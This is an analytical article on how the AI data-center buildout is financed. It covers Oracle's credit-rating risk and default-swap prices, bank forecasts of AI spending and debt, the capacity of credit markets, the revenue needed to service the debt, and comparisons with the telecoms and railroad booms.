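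S&P could also cut Oracle's rating if it stops expecting the company to have positive free cash flow by the fiscal year ending in May 2029, or if it takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry.

PPC Land reports that S&P adds the $260 billion of future leases to Oracle's debt. The debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 3.6 can't include all of them, because the leases alone are almost nine times Oracle's EBITDA. S&P more likely adds each lease as the building opens and starts bringing in revenue.

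Some critics think Oracle's debt should already be rated junk. On a call four days after the downgrade, S&P said Oracle's ratios were not investment grade at the time. It kept Oracle at investment grade because it expects the company to collect cash in the third to fifth years of its AI contracts, according to Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, objects that S&P also called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility. The criticism is fair because the rating depends on a forecast that S&P has little confidence in.

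Koharki's other main objection is weaker. S&P forecasts that Oracle's debt will rise by 412% from 2022 to 2028 and its interest by only 271%, which Koharki says is possible only if interest rates on the debt fall substantially. But Oracle owed about $76 billion in 2022, and a 412% increase would bring that to roughly $390 billion, almost exactly its current borrowing plus the $260 billion of leases. S&P therefore probably counts leases as debt but may treat much of their cost as rent, so interest could grow more slowly than debt even without a large fall in rates.

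### The price of insurance against default

Investors can insure Oracle's bonds by buying credit default swaps for a yearly fee. On 4 December 2026, five-year cover cost a record 384.87 basis points a year, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that price, insuring $10 million of bonds costs about $385,000 a year.

The price gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption, then:

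yearly chance of default ≈ 3.85% ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.4%

Over five years, that comes to 1 − e^(−0.064 × 5), or about 27%. The same calculation for earlier dates shows how quickly the price has risen:

| Date | Price (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 40 | 3% |
| April 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| Around the start of August 2026 | 215 | 16% |
| 25 November 2026 | 356 | 26% |
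| 4 December 2026 | 385 | 27% |

The first two prices come from Bahure, and the November price comes from Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). Swaps on the other hyperscalers cost around 80 basis points in August, which implies about 6%.

The true chance of default is probably well below 27%. Sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk, and demand from banks near their lending limits also pushes up the price. But neither explains why the price rose so much more for Oracle than for the others.

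### What has happened since July

Moody's kept its Oracle rating at Baa2, equivalent to BBB, on 2 November, with a negative outlook. It noted that Oracle's free cash flow was negative $35 billion over the 12 months to August, and that its AI projects could cost more than $500 billion in total, including leased buildings, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Fitch rated Oracle BBB in August, and S&P's rating was still BBB- on 4 December.

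Oracle tried to reassure lenders in February by promising to sell bonds only once in 2026. It then sold the $10 billion of notes in November, along with $10 billion of shares.

Five days before that sale, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional money for AI through its 2030 financial year, according to Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). The November sale used up the whole amount. The limit doesn't cover the refinancing of old debt. Oracle also plans to use vendor financing, which lets it pay suppliers for equipment later and can be as much of a burden as a bond.

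The share sales did help bondholders, because Oracle doesn't have to repay shareholders. It had sold another $20 billion of shares over the summer, bringing the total since June to about $40 billion, almost enough to cover the deficit S&P expects for the year. This came partly at the expense of existing shareholders, because Oracle sold the November shares for $116 each, 11% below the last closing price before the sale.

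On 20 November, Oracle said it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract. It expects positive free cash flow from the second half of its 2028 financial year and at least $30 billion the following year, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

Two weeks later, reports that OpenAI had missed its quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20% sent Oracle's shares down 7.8% and the yield on its 2031 bonds up to 8.47%. At that yield, someone who had paid $1,000 for the November note due in 2031, which has a 7.45% coupon, would have lost about $40. Even if Oracle has enough money to build OpenAI's data centers, it could be in trouble if OpenAI can't pay to use them.

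### If Oracle fell to junk

Investors call a company that drops from investment grade to junk a fallen angel. Funds that track an investment-grade index have to sell its bonds when the index removes them. Under their own rules, some other funds and insurers must sell within a set time, while others can keep the bonds but not buy more. Insurers generally have to hold more capital against junk bonds, which gives them a reason to sell even when no rule requires it.

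One more cut by S&P wouldn't set off all of this selling, because Bloomberg's main US index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Moody's or Fitch would also have to lower Oracle by two steps from the ratings above. In the summer, Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, described the danger as medium-term.

If Oracle were downgraded to junk, investors selling its bonds might struggle to find buyers. The US junk bond market is worth roughly $1.5 trillion, and Oracle owes about $140 billion. Junk bond funds also limit how much they lend to one company, so Oracle's bonds might have to become much cheaper to attract enough money. If the yield on a ten-year bond with an 8% coupon rose from 8% to 9%, its price would fall from $1,000 to about $935.

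Investors have probably already partly prepared for a cut in Oracle's rating to junk. In July, the yield on its ten-year bonds was closer to junk levels than to investment-grade levels, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. If more investors sell before a cut, fewer will have to sell on the day it happens.

A downgrade would also raise Oracle's costs directly. Ranganathan reports that the terms of $14 billion of debt for a data center campus in Michigan depend on Oracle's rating, as does the interest rate on a $10 billion credit line. Electricity suppliers also consider credit. A few weeks before the S&P downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

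### How safe the other four are

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could survive a severe downturn. If their operating cash flow fell by half, their debt would equal between about nine months of cash flow, at Microsoft, and two years, at Amazon. They could also cut capital spending, although they would still have to replace worn-out chips and pay for equipment they had already ordered. After the same fall in cash flow, Oracle's debt would equal almost nine years of it.

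Even so, their credit quality is declining. The five companies' bonds and loans grew more than 40%, from about $434 billion in the spring to roughly $620 billion in early December. Nearly all of the increase came from the four stronger companies, whose cash flow is growing much more slowly than their debt.

They also share some of Oracle's exposure to OpenAI, which has promised to spend about $250 billion with Microsoft, according to Bahure. Microsoft could afford to lose that income much more easily than Oracle could lose its OpenAI contract.

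Bondholders can lose money on a slightly weaker company even if it never misses a payment, because doubts about it lower the price of its bonds. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, complained to Ranganathan that bond investors in Oracle "get the downside risks but don't get as much upside". The same is true, to a lesser degree, of lenders to the other four companies.

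## Forecasts of total AI spending and the debt it requires

Four of the five companies can easily carry their current debt, but forecasters expect them and their landlords to borrow far more. One projection that circulated in July 2026 put the cost of AI infrastructure at $11 trillion, with debt markets financing about $7 trillion of it. It is unclear who made this projection, which years it covers or how much cash flow it assumes. Forecasts from several banks and Van Nieuwerburgh are a better guide because they were published with more of the reasoning behind them.

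### From gigawatts to dollars

The forecasts all rest on roughly the same sums:

spending = gigawatts built × cost per gigawatt

debt = spending − cash from the companies' businesses − new equity

Forecasters measure data centers by the electricity they can draw, because it limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Van Nieuwerburgh starts with a campus of 200 megawatts, a fifth of a gigawatt:

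| Part of the campus | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building and cooling | 200 megawatts × $11 million | $2.2 billion |
| Substations and grid connections | | $0.4 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | 140 megawatts × $40 million | $5.6 billion |
| Total | | $8.2 billion |

Five of these campuses make a gigawatt, which therefore costs $41 billion. In the September 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts in the US by 2032:

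183 × $41 billion ≈ $7.5 trillion

The draft's total for 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion because it also includes work on another 118 gigawatts that developers would finish later. Rising prices may account for some of the $2.8 trillion difference. Van Nieuwerburgh expects costs to rise about 4% a year, according to a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*.

The number of gigawatts is the least certain part of the calculation. The US had about 50 gigawatts of data centers in March 2026 and another 36 under construction. Under the forecast, developers would build 183 gigawatts in a few years, more than three times the existing total. A 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 homes by Van Nieuwerburgh's own comparison, so 183 gigawatts would use as much as 155 million homes, more than the US has. Connecting a large site to the grid can also take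 several years.

Developers also announce projects they never build. Van Nieuwerburgh allows for this by counting only half of the capacity that has no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). The 50% share is a sensible guess.

The estimate has changed a lot from one draft to the next:

| Draft | Completed by 2032 | Total spending | Yearly share of US GDP |
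|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 200 gigawatts | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| September 2026 | 183 gigawatts, plus work on 118 more | $10.3 trillion | 3.6% |
| October 2026 | 188 gigawatts | nearly $9 trillion | 3.2% |

EconoTimes notes that the last two drafts don't explain why the total fell by more than $1.3 trillion in a month. The drop is about twice what the five companies owed in bonds and loans in early December. The $10.3 trillion figure is probably best read as roughly $10 trillion if most of the announced projects go ahead.

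### How much of the spending becomes debt

The five companies' businesses were bringing in roughly $700 billion of operating cash flow a year by late 2026. If that amount never grew and they put all of it into American data centers for eight years, they would supply $5.6 trillion of the $10.3 trillion and need to raise the other $4.7 trillion from lenders and shareholders. If it grew by 10% a year, they would supply $8.0 trillion and need to raise $2.3 trillion, so a fairly ordinary disagreement about growth can halve the amount they need from outside. Both cases overstate what the companies could supply, because they also pay dividends, repay old debt and build in other countries.

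Published forecasts disagree about the debt share at least as much. Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to need $2.9 trillion of computing investment from 2025 to 2028. More than half would come from outside investors, but some of that would be equity, and debt would pay for only about 40% of the total. JPMorgan's forecast in June 2026 was $5.5 trillion through 2030, with $4.1 trillion, or 75%, from debt. The July projection falls between them at 64%. These shares lead to very different amounts of debt for the same $10.3 trillion of spending:

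| Debt share taken from | Share | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 40% | $4.1 trillion |
| The July projection | 64% | $6.6 trillion |
| JPMorgan | 75% | $7.7 trillion |

JPMorgan's share seems inconsistent with its other forecasts. According to Fortune (2026), the bank expects hyperscalers to generate more than $900 billion of operating cash flow in 2027 and to have more than $1.1 trillion of capital spending. Those figures imply a shortfall of about $200 billion, less than a fifth of capital spending.

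This is probably because JPMorgan also counts borrowing by landlords and project companies, which repay it gradually with the rent hyperscalers pay them. Coinlive reports that JPMorgan expects loans to cover 85% of project costs on average. If that average applies only to projects that use debt, $4.1 trillion of loans would help fund about $4.8 trillion of projects, and companies would build the other $700 billion or so of projects without borrowing.

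Some projects already borrow more than 85% of their cost. In June 2026, the data center developer Hut 8 sold $4.25 billion of bonds to build its Beacon Point site in Texas. The bonds covered 95% of the cost, according to J.P. Morgan, which led the sale, and the owners had to put in only about $220 million. Lenders accepted this because a highly rated tenant had already leased the whole site for 15 years and agreed to pay for its taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as rent.

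The share of AI spending funded by debt probably depends most on how companies pay for chips. In Morgan Stanley's forecast, as Van Nieuwerburgh explains it, hyperscalers mostly buy the chips with their own money, while lenders pay for 70% to 80% of the buildings and power supply. Buildings and power make up a third of the cost of a campus, so borrowing 75% of that part funds about 24% of the total. Borrowing 75% of the cost of the chips too would triple the debt. JPMorgan strategist Tarek Hamid thinks borrowing for data centers will level off around 2028, while borrowing for chips keeps growing into 2030, according to *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia’s favor. Here’s why*.

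### The rival forecasts

Goldman Sachs forecasts $5.3 trillion of capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone from the 2025 to 2030 financial years, according to Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026). Goldman's total is nearly as much as JPMorgan expects for all AI infrastructure, partly because it includes spending such as Amazon's warehouses. The Chinese investment bank CICC expects the AI buildout to need $3.5 trillion of outside funding over five years. In November 2026, PIMCO's chief executive gave a figure of about $10 trillion over five years.

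| Forecast | Period | What it covers | Spending | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 2025–2028 | Computing for hyperscalers | $2.9 trillion | about $1.15 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | 2025–2030 | All capital spending by four companies | $5.3 trillion | |
| JPMorgan, June 2026 | To 2030 | AI infrastructure | $5.5 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| July 2026 projection | Unclear | AI infrastructure | $11 trillion | about $7 trillion |
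| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | 2025–2032 | US data centers, power and equipment | $10.3 trillion | |
| PIMCO's chief executive, November 2026 | Five years | AI buildout | about $10 trillion | |
| CICC | Five years | Outside funding for AI | | $3.5 trillion, including any equity |

Goldman's forecast averages about $0.9 trillion a year, JPMorgan's $1.1 trillion, Van Nieuwerburgh's $1.3 trillion and the PIMCO figure $2 trillion. The five hyperscalers were heading for roughly $785 billion of capital spending in 2026. Spending would have to rise only moderately from that level and then hold steady to match the first three forecasts. It would have to average more than twice the 2026 level to match the PIMCO figure, although companies other than these five would provide some of the spending.

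Banks have mostly revised their forecasts upward. JPMorgan added $400 billion to its forecast between November 2025 and June 2026, and Goldman Sachs added $800 billion after one round of quarterly results. These forecasts largely follow what the companies say they will spend, so agreement among three banks is not independent confirmation. Some forecasters also have a financial interest in the outcome. JPMorgan earns fees from arranging these bond sales, and PIMCO was the largest lender to Hyperion.

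### Yearly borrowing, checked against 2026

Single-year forecasts are easier to test. By early December 2026, the five companies had sold about $304 billion of bonds in all currencies, including Amazon's convertible.

| Forecast for 2026 | Amount | What it counts | Sold by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Ma in July | $175 billion | The five | about $304 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, July | about $250 billion | The five | about $304 billion |
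| S&P, July | $400 billion | Hyperscalers and related companies | about $354 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | nearly $570 billion | AI-related debt worldwide | perhaps $420 billion in bonds |

The $175 billion forecast was already out of date when Ma reported it on 17 July, because Murugaboopathy's count had reached $194 billion ten days earlier. The forecast may have covered only dollar bonds, but those also passed $175 billion by the end of October. Goldman's forecast was closer but still about a fifth too low.

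S&P's forecast was more accurate. It counted $225 billion by midyear from hyperscalers and "related entities" such as Nvidia, according to Ma, and expected the second half to be slightly slower. Adding $25 billion each for Nvidia and SpaceX to the five companies' total gives about $354 billion. That figure excludes most of December and any smaller related companies.

Morgan Stanley's forecast is the hardest to check because it uses a broader definition of AI debt than other banks. DWealth News' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt* reports that Goldman, using a narrower definition, was tracking nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt for 2026. In July, Bank of America counted $270 billion of AI-related bonds, including $194 billion from hyperscalers. If that ratio held, AI-related bonds had reached about $420 billion by early December. Bank loans and private deals, such as the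 $35 billion that Apollo and Blackstone raised for Anthropic's chips, could cover much of the remaining gap.

For 2027, Goldman expects the hyperscalers to borrow $400 billion, about a third more than they had by early December 2026. The July forecast that Ma reported was $300 billion a year from then on. Given how the 2026 forecasts turned out, $400 billion looks more believable. The main reason for doubt is that Alphabet, Oracle and Meta have begun to sell shares or plan to, which could replace some of the bonds. SpaceX would add an estimated $375 billion of debt from 2026 to 2030 to the hyperscalers' borrowing.

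### Could the markets absorb it?

The US corporate bond market is worth very roughly $12 trillion, and the world's around $35 trillion. Trillions of dollars of new AI debt would be large beside either:

| New debt | Compared with US corporate bonds | Compared with the world's |
|---|---|---|
| CICC, $3.5 trillion | 29% | 10% |
| JPMorgan, $4.1 trillion | 34% | 12% |
| July projection, $7 trillion | 58% | 20% |

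These percentages overstate the problem in one way, because much of the money would come from banks, private credit funds and other lenders. In November 2025, JPMorgan expected only $1.5 trillion to come from investment-grade bonds over five years, and about $150 billion from leveraged finance (junk bonds and loans to companies that already have a lot of debt), according to InvestmentNews' *AI's $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025).

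The investment-grade part seems manageable. It averages $300 billion a year, the same amount the five companies sold in 2026, when their spreads rose by only about 10 basis points on most maturities. Vanguard counted $132 billion of their dollar bonds in seven months, or 11% of new US investment-grade bonds, so the market was on pace for about $2 trillion over the full year. If the companies sell $400 billion in 2027 and raise 30% of it in other currencies, the same share as in 2026, their dollar bonds will make up about 14% of a market that size.

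But most of those $2 trillion of bonds replace old ones, while AI bonds mostly require new money from investors. If the US corporate bond market grew by 5% a year, net lending to all US companies combined would be about $600 billion in the first year. The $280 billion of dollar bonds in the 2027 example would take up nearly half of that.

Funding may run short sooner outside the bond market. If JPMorgan's November breakdown of funding sources still holds, about $2.4 trillion of its $4.1 trillion forecast has to come from sources other than investment-grade bonds and leveraged finance. That is nearly as much as all private credit worldwide in 2025, which the Bank for International Settlements put at almost $2.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Technology companies of all kinds had already taken 44% of US direct lending by then, up from 22% in 2010. Banks and securitization will provide some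 of the $2.4 trillion, but private lenders who want to spread their risks can lend less to AI than the size of their funds suggests.

Governments will be borrowing from the same investors. According to Ma, the research firm Capital Economics calculated in July that if borrowing continued at the pace of the first half of the year, US companies and the government would together sell more bonds in 2026, relative to GDP, than in any year on record outside the pandemic.

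Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit "may determine the pace of the AI revolution". Van Nieuwerburgh expects higher interest rates to do little to slow the data center buildout, and told reporters that developers are "so gung-ho to build these things" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*).

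The evidence from 2026 favors Van Nieuwerburgh's view for the strong companies, which kept borrowing as their spreads widened. Brill's view fits Oracle better, and probably also developers that depend on a single tenant.

A total of $3.5 trillion to $4 trillion over five years seems possible if lenders get somewhat higher yields and borrowers use every kind of debt. Seven trillion dollars over the same period would average $1.4 trillion a year, more than twice the $600 billion above, and would probably require much higher yields or much more bank lending. Over ten years, it would average $700 billion a year, so its feasibility depends heavily on the dates, which the July projection does not give.

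### What revenue would service the debt?

Lenders also need AI to earn enough to repay them. JPMorgan calculated in November 2025 that AI would have to bring in about $650 billion a year, indefinitely, for investors to earn a 10% return. CICC's figure is about $1 trillion a year.

Suppose the industry owes JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion at 7% interest, a plausible average for a mixture of safe bonds and riskier project loans, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of its revenue:

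| | JPMorgan's revenue | CICC's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $650 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Running costs | $260 billion | $400 billion |
| Interest | $287 billion | $287 billion |
| Left to repay debt, replace chips and reward shareholders | $103 billion | $313 billion |

Either amount would cover the interest. Repaying $4.1 trillion over 20 years would take another $205 billion a year. On these assumptions, JPMorgan's $650 billion wouldn't cover both, but CICC's $1 trillion would, with about $108 billion left over.

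The venture investor Tunguz gets a higher figure by requiring profits well above the interest owed. Interest on $4 trillion at 6.5% to 7.5% is $260 billion to $300 billion a year, and lenders to an investment-grade company might want profits of three times that. At gross margins of 60% to 70%, the industry would need $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion of revenue a year. Gross margins leave out the costs of research, sales and administration, so the revenue needed would be higher still.

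AI revenue today is much lower than any of these figures, though nobody has an exact count. Tunguz cites more than $50 billion a year at AWS, including its own chips, and more than $13 billion at Microsoft. The Microsoft figure seems to date from early 2025, so the current one is surely much higher. The two add up to at least $63 billion, excluding Google and AI developers' direct sales.

Total cloud revenue gives a looser upper estimate of AI revenue. AWS and Google Cloud had combined revenue of roughly $300 billion a year by autumn 2026, but much of it came from ordinary storage, databases and website hosting.

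Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' would count some money twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays AWS $60 for computing, the two companies report $160 of revenue between them, but only the law firm's $100 comes from outside the industry and can service the industry's debt.

Revenue would have to grow about 60% a year from the $63 billion floor to reach $650 billion in five years, or 74% a year to reach $1 trillion. Actual revenue is above that floor, so the growth needed is lower. Google Cloud doubled its revenue in the year to September 2026 and AWS grew by 39%, so JPMorgan's figure is ambitious but no longer looks implausible. Some of the return will never appear as AI revenue. When Meta uses its data centers to choose better advertisements, it records the extra money as advertising sales.

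Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts total spending of $10.3 trillion, about twice the $5.1 trillion JPMorgan forecast in November. For a 10% return, the buildout would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year, or roughly 9% of US GDP, within six years, according to Brown. That is nearly six times the revenue needed in JPMorgan's forecast.

### How chip life changes the answer

Chip replacement probably explains much of that gap. A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, so JPMorgan's $650 billion leaves $140 billion for running costs and new chips. If half of the $5.1 trillion goes to chips that last five years, replacing them alone costs about $510 billion a year. JPMorgan therefore seems to treat the whole investment as permanent, which is reasonable for land and perhaps for power lines, but not for chips.

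A stricter method asks how much an asset has to earn each year to repay its cost, plus a 10% return, before it wears out:

yearly payment = cost × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−years)

A $1,000 chip has to earn $264 a year if it lasts five years, or $315 a year if it lasts four. The table applies this calculation to Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion, assuming that about two-thirds goes to computing equipment and the rest to buildings and power infrastructure that last 20 years. Running costs are again assumed to take 40% of revenue.

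| Life of the equipment | Equipment has to earn | Buildings and power have to earn | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $2.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $4.3 trillion |
| 5 years | $1.9 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 6 years | $1.6 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 8 years | $1.3 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $2.8 trillion |

The five-year row matches Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.7 trillion. The match may be partly luck, since other combinations of chip life and running costs give the same answer, but it shows that the figure isn't absurd. The figure is harsh in one respect, because some of the $10.3 trillion pays for sites that won't open or earn anything until after 2032.

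If chips last four years instead of five, the industry needs about $600 billion more revenue a year. An extra percentage point of interest on $7 trillion of debt costs $70 billion a year. The industry's ability to repay its debt therefore depends far more on whether servers still earn money in their fifth year than on the fractions of a percentage point that lenders negotiate.

Companies may also keep borrowing after they finish building data centers, because they will have to replace the equipment inside. Filling 183 gigawatts with equipment costs about $5.1 trillion at today's prices, so replacing it every five years would cost about $1 trillion a year. That is more than JPMorgan expects hyperscalers to have in operating cash flow in 2027. Hamid expects chips to rise from roughly 50% of yearly AI spending to 60% by 2030, partly because old ones will need replacing. Replacement could cost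 less if owners keep using older chips for less demanding work, or if each new chip does the work of several old ones and demand doesn't grow to match.

Van Nieuwerburgh expects demand to grow at least that much, because people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. But even if cheaper AI fills the data centers, their owners could still earn too little to repay their debt. If the price of using AI falls by half, customers have to use twice as much to keep revenue level. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, at a much lower price than the best American models, investors worried that American developers would lose revenue and cut their spending, according to Ma.

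## Comparisons with the dot-com and telecoms bust

Kimi K3 came out during a sell-off in technology shares, with chip companies falling hardest. By Friday 17 July 2026, Apple had overtaken Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. According to Ma, SpaceX's shares were 45% below their high and had dropped below their $135 IPO price. The same day, Citi warned that a fall in AI investment could cause a mild recession.

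Comparisons with the bust of 2000 to 2002 were already common. *Borrowing by AI companies represents a ‘mounting potential threat’* (Paoli, 2025) reports one that Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, made in December 2025. Zandi pointed out that big technology companies were selling more bonds than in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation, and that the internet companies of that time had little debt.

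The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book on the American railroad boom of the 1870s, says that was the last time private investors put money into a new kind of infrastructure on a scale similar to AI spending. *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026) puts that scale at 2% to 3% of GDP. In July, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published a paper that compared AI with the canal, railway and dot-com booms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*.

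Anders Persson, who oversees bond investing at the fund manager Nuveen, is less worried than Zandi because today's borrowers have strong cash flow. His argument is about how easily the companies can repay their debt, so it only partly conflicts with Zandi's point about how much they borrow.

### Start-ups sold shares, and telecoms companies sold bonds

"The dot-com bust" usually refers to two events that happened at about the same time, the collapse of internet start-ups and the collapse of telecoms companies. Internet start-ups such as Pets.com raised money mainly by selling shares. When Pets.com closed in November 2000, its shareholders lost nearly everything, but it had few lenders to hurt. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

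Telecoms companies, by contrast, borrowed heavily. In the five years after a 1996 law opened the American phone market to more competition, they invested more than $500 billion in fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. They borrowed most of the money, and sold over $500 billion of bonds in the US from 1996 to 2001, according to Quartz. Fiber accounted for only part of the spending, a little over $100 billion from 1998 to 2000, according to the IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025).

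Zandi's comparison therefore sets AI companies against the group that borrowed least. The telecoms industry is a better match. It issued $500 billion of bonds over six years, an average of about $83 billion a year, or 0.9% of US GDP at the time. The five hyperscalers' $304 billion of bonds in 2026 also comes to about 0.9% of GDP. However, they have borrowed at that pace for one year, compared with the telecoms industry's six.

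### How the telecoms debt failed

Telecoms companies justified their borrowing with a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Quartz traces the claim partly to WorldCom, one of the largest borrowers. Traffic was really doubling about once a year, and the gap between the two rates grows very quickly:

| Years later | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days | Traffic if it doubles every year |
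|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times as much | 2 times |
| 2 | 158 times | 4 times |
| 3 | about 2,000 times | 8 times |

Demand was doubling every year, but several companies had built networks for the same customers, so they had to compete on price. The price of capacity fell by more than 90%, according to the business site Development Corporate. Suppose a company has $100 million of yearly sales and owes $50 million a year in interest. If its traffic quadruples while its prices fall by 90%, its sales drop to $40 million, which is not enough to pay the interest.

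Many of these companies had also been spending more than they earned, so they needed new loans to finish their networks and pay off old debts. Once lenders stopped lending, the companies ran out of money even though their traffic was still growing. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion, after admitting that its accounts were false. That month, the head of the US telecoms regulator told senators that the industry owed a trillion dollars, "much of which will never be repaid".

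WorldCom's bondholders received 35.7 cents on the dollar, in bonds and shares of the company that emerged from bankruptcy. Across the telecoms sector, bond investors recovered just over 20%, according to Quartz. That average probably covers only the companies that defaulted. It can't cover all $500 billion of bonds, because the large, established phone companies kept paying. If it is roughly right, many bondholders did much worse than WorldCom's.

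Shareholders did even worse than lenders when the telecoms boom ended. Thoelcke (2026) points out in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* that "the lenders collected first". WorldCom's old shares became worthless.

### The borrowers then and now

| | Telecoms boom | Hyperscalers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Many borrowers never made any | All five are profitable |
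| Debt | About $1 trillion in 2002 | About $620 billion of bonds and loans |
| Yearly investment at its highest | 1.0% to 1.2% of US GDP | About 2.4%, including spending abroad |
| Use of capacity | About 5% of fiber in 2001 | Few empty data centers |
| Life of the main asset | Decades for fiber | Five or six years for chips |
| Help from suppliers | Loans to customers | Investments in customers, and guarantees |

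The telecoms industry's $1 trillion is about $1.8 trillion in today's dollars, nearly three times the hyperscalers' bonds and loans. Adding leases and other commitments would close that gap, but those payments are mostly due over many years.

The best argument for the hyperscalers is that they have other businesses. A company like Global Crossing had little income besides what its network earned when prices collapsed. If AI earned nothing, Google would still sell search advertising, Amazon would still run its online store, and interest would take only a small part of the cash they bring in. Four of the five owe about a year's earnings or less, while the average US investment-grade company owes just under three years' earnings, according to an estimate by the fund manager M&G that Quartz cites.

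The best counterargument is that lenders shouldn't judge a boom by its borrowers' current finances. Quartz argues that wrong demand forecasts, not weak balance sheets, started the telecoms bust. This is overstated for companies that never made a profit, but it fits WorldCom, which had an investment-grade rating until about two months before its bankruptcy. WorldCom is an unusual case, though, because it falsified its accounts, and nobody has found anything similar at the hyperscalers.

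The four largest American internet companies generated $237 billion of free cash flow in 2024 and $200 billion in 2025. In the September quarter of 2026, three of the four had negative free cash flow.

But the hyperscalers can build less if demand disappoints, and their other businesses would still cover their bills. Most telecoms companies couldn't cut back this way because a half-finished network earned them nothing. Persson's case therefore seems the stronger one for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. It is much weaker for Oracle, whose debt is large compared with its earnings and whose AI business depends heavily on OpenAI.

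### How large the boom is compared with earlier ones

The March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper compares average yearly investment in several American infrastructure booms. The AI range below comes from the September and October drafts:

| Boom | Years | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI (forecast) | 2025–2032 | 3.2% to 3.6% |
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
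| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

The older figures are uncertain. A chart in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts peak railroad investment at 2.2% of GDP, below Van Nieuwerburgh's average, and peak electrification investment at only 0.5%. An average can't be higher than a peak, so the two sources must measure investment or GDP differently. AI ranks first and railroads second in both.

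The five hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 is on track to reach about 2.4% of US GDP, the same as the railroads' average. This is a forecast, while the figures for earlier booms measure what was built. It includes spending on foreign data centers and Amazon's warehouses but leaves out spending by data center landlords and smaller companies.

Much of the AI spending also goes to equipment that wears out quickly. Computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so buildings and power supply would account for only about 1.1% to 1.2% of GDP a year in Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast. That is half the railroads' share and close to electrification's. Investment in assets that will last 20 years therefore looks large but not unprecedented.

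Ahamed's comparison is worrying mainly because AI, like the railroads, depends on private lenders, who can decide to stop lending. A boom's size alone isn't enough to predict whether it will end badly. The US government paid for most of the highway system out of fuel taxes, so no wave of bond defaults followed. Private investors paid for the railroads, and in 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it couldn't sell enough of the Northern Pacific Railway's bonds, and a financial panic followed.

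### Empty fiber and busy chips

By 2001, about 95% of installed fiber was "dark", or carrying no signals, according to Development Corporate. This figure exaggerates the waste. Companies deliberately laid spare strands because digging a trench costs much more than the fiber in it. Better equipment then let each strand carry far more traffic, which left even more strands unused.

Probably the biggest difference between the two booms is that AI data centers have more demand than they can meet for now, whereas telecoms companies were already short of customers while they were still building. In early 2026, data center landlords had few vacancies, and customers were still competing for older chips.

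But busy servers aren't necessarily profitable, because a developer can use investors' money to fill a data center with work its own customers don't pay for. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November that circular financing, in which companies invest in their own customers, is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

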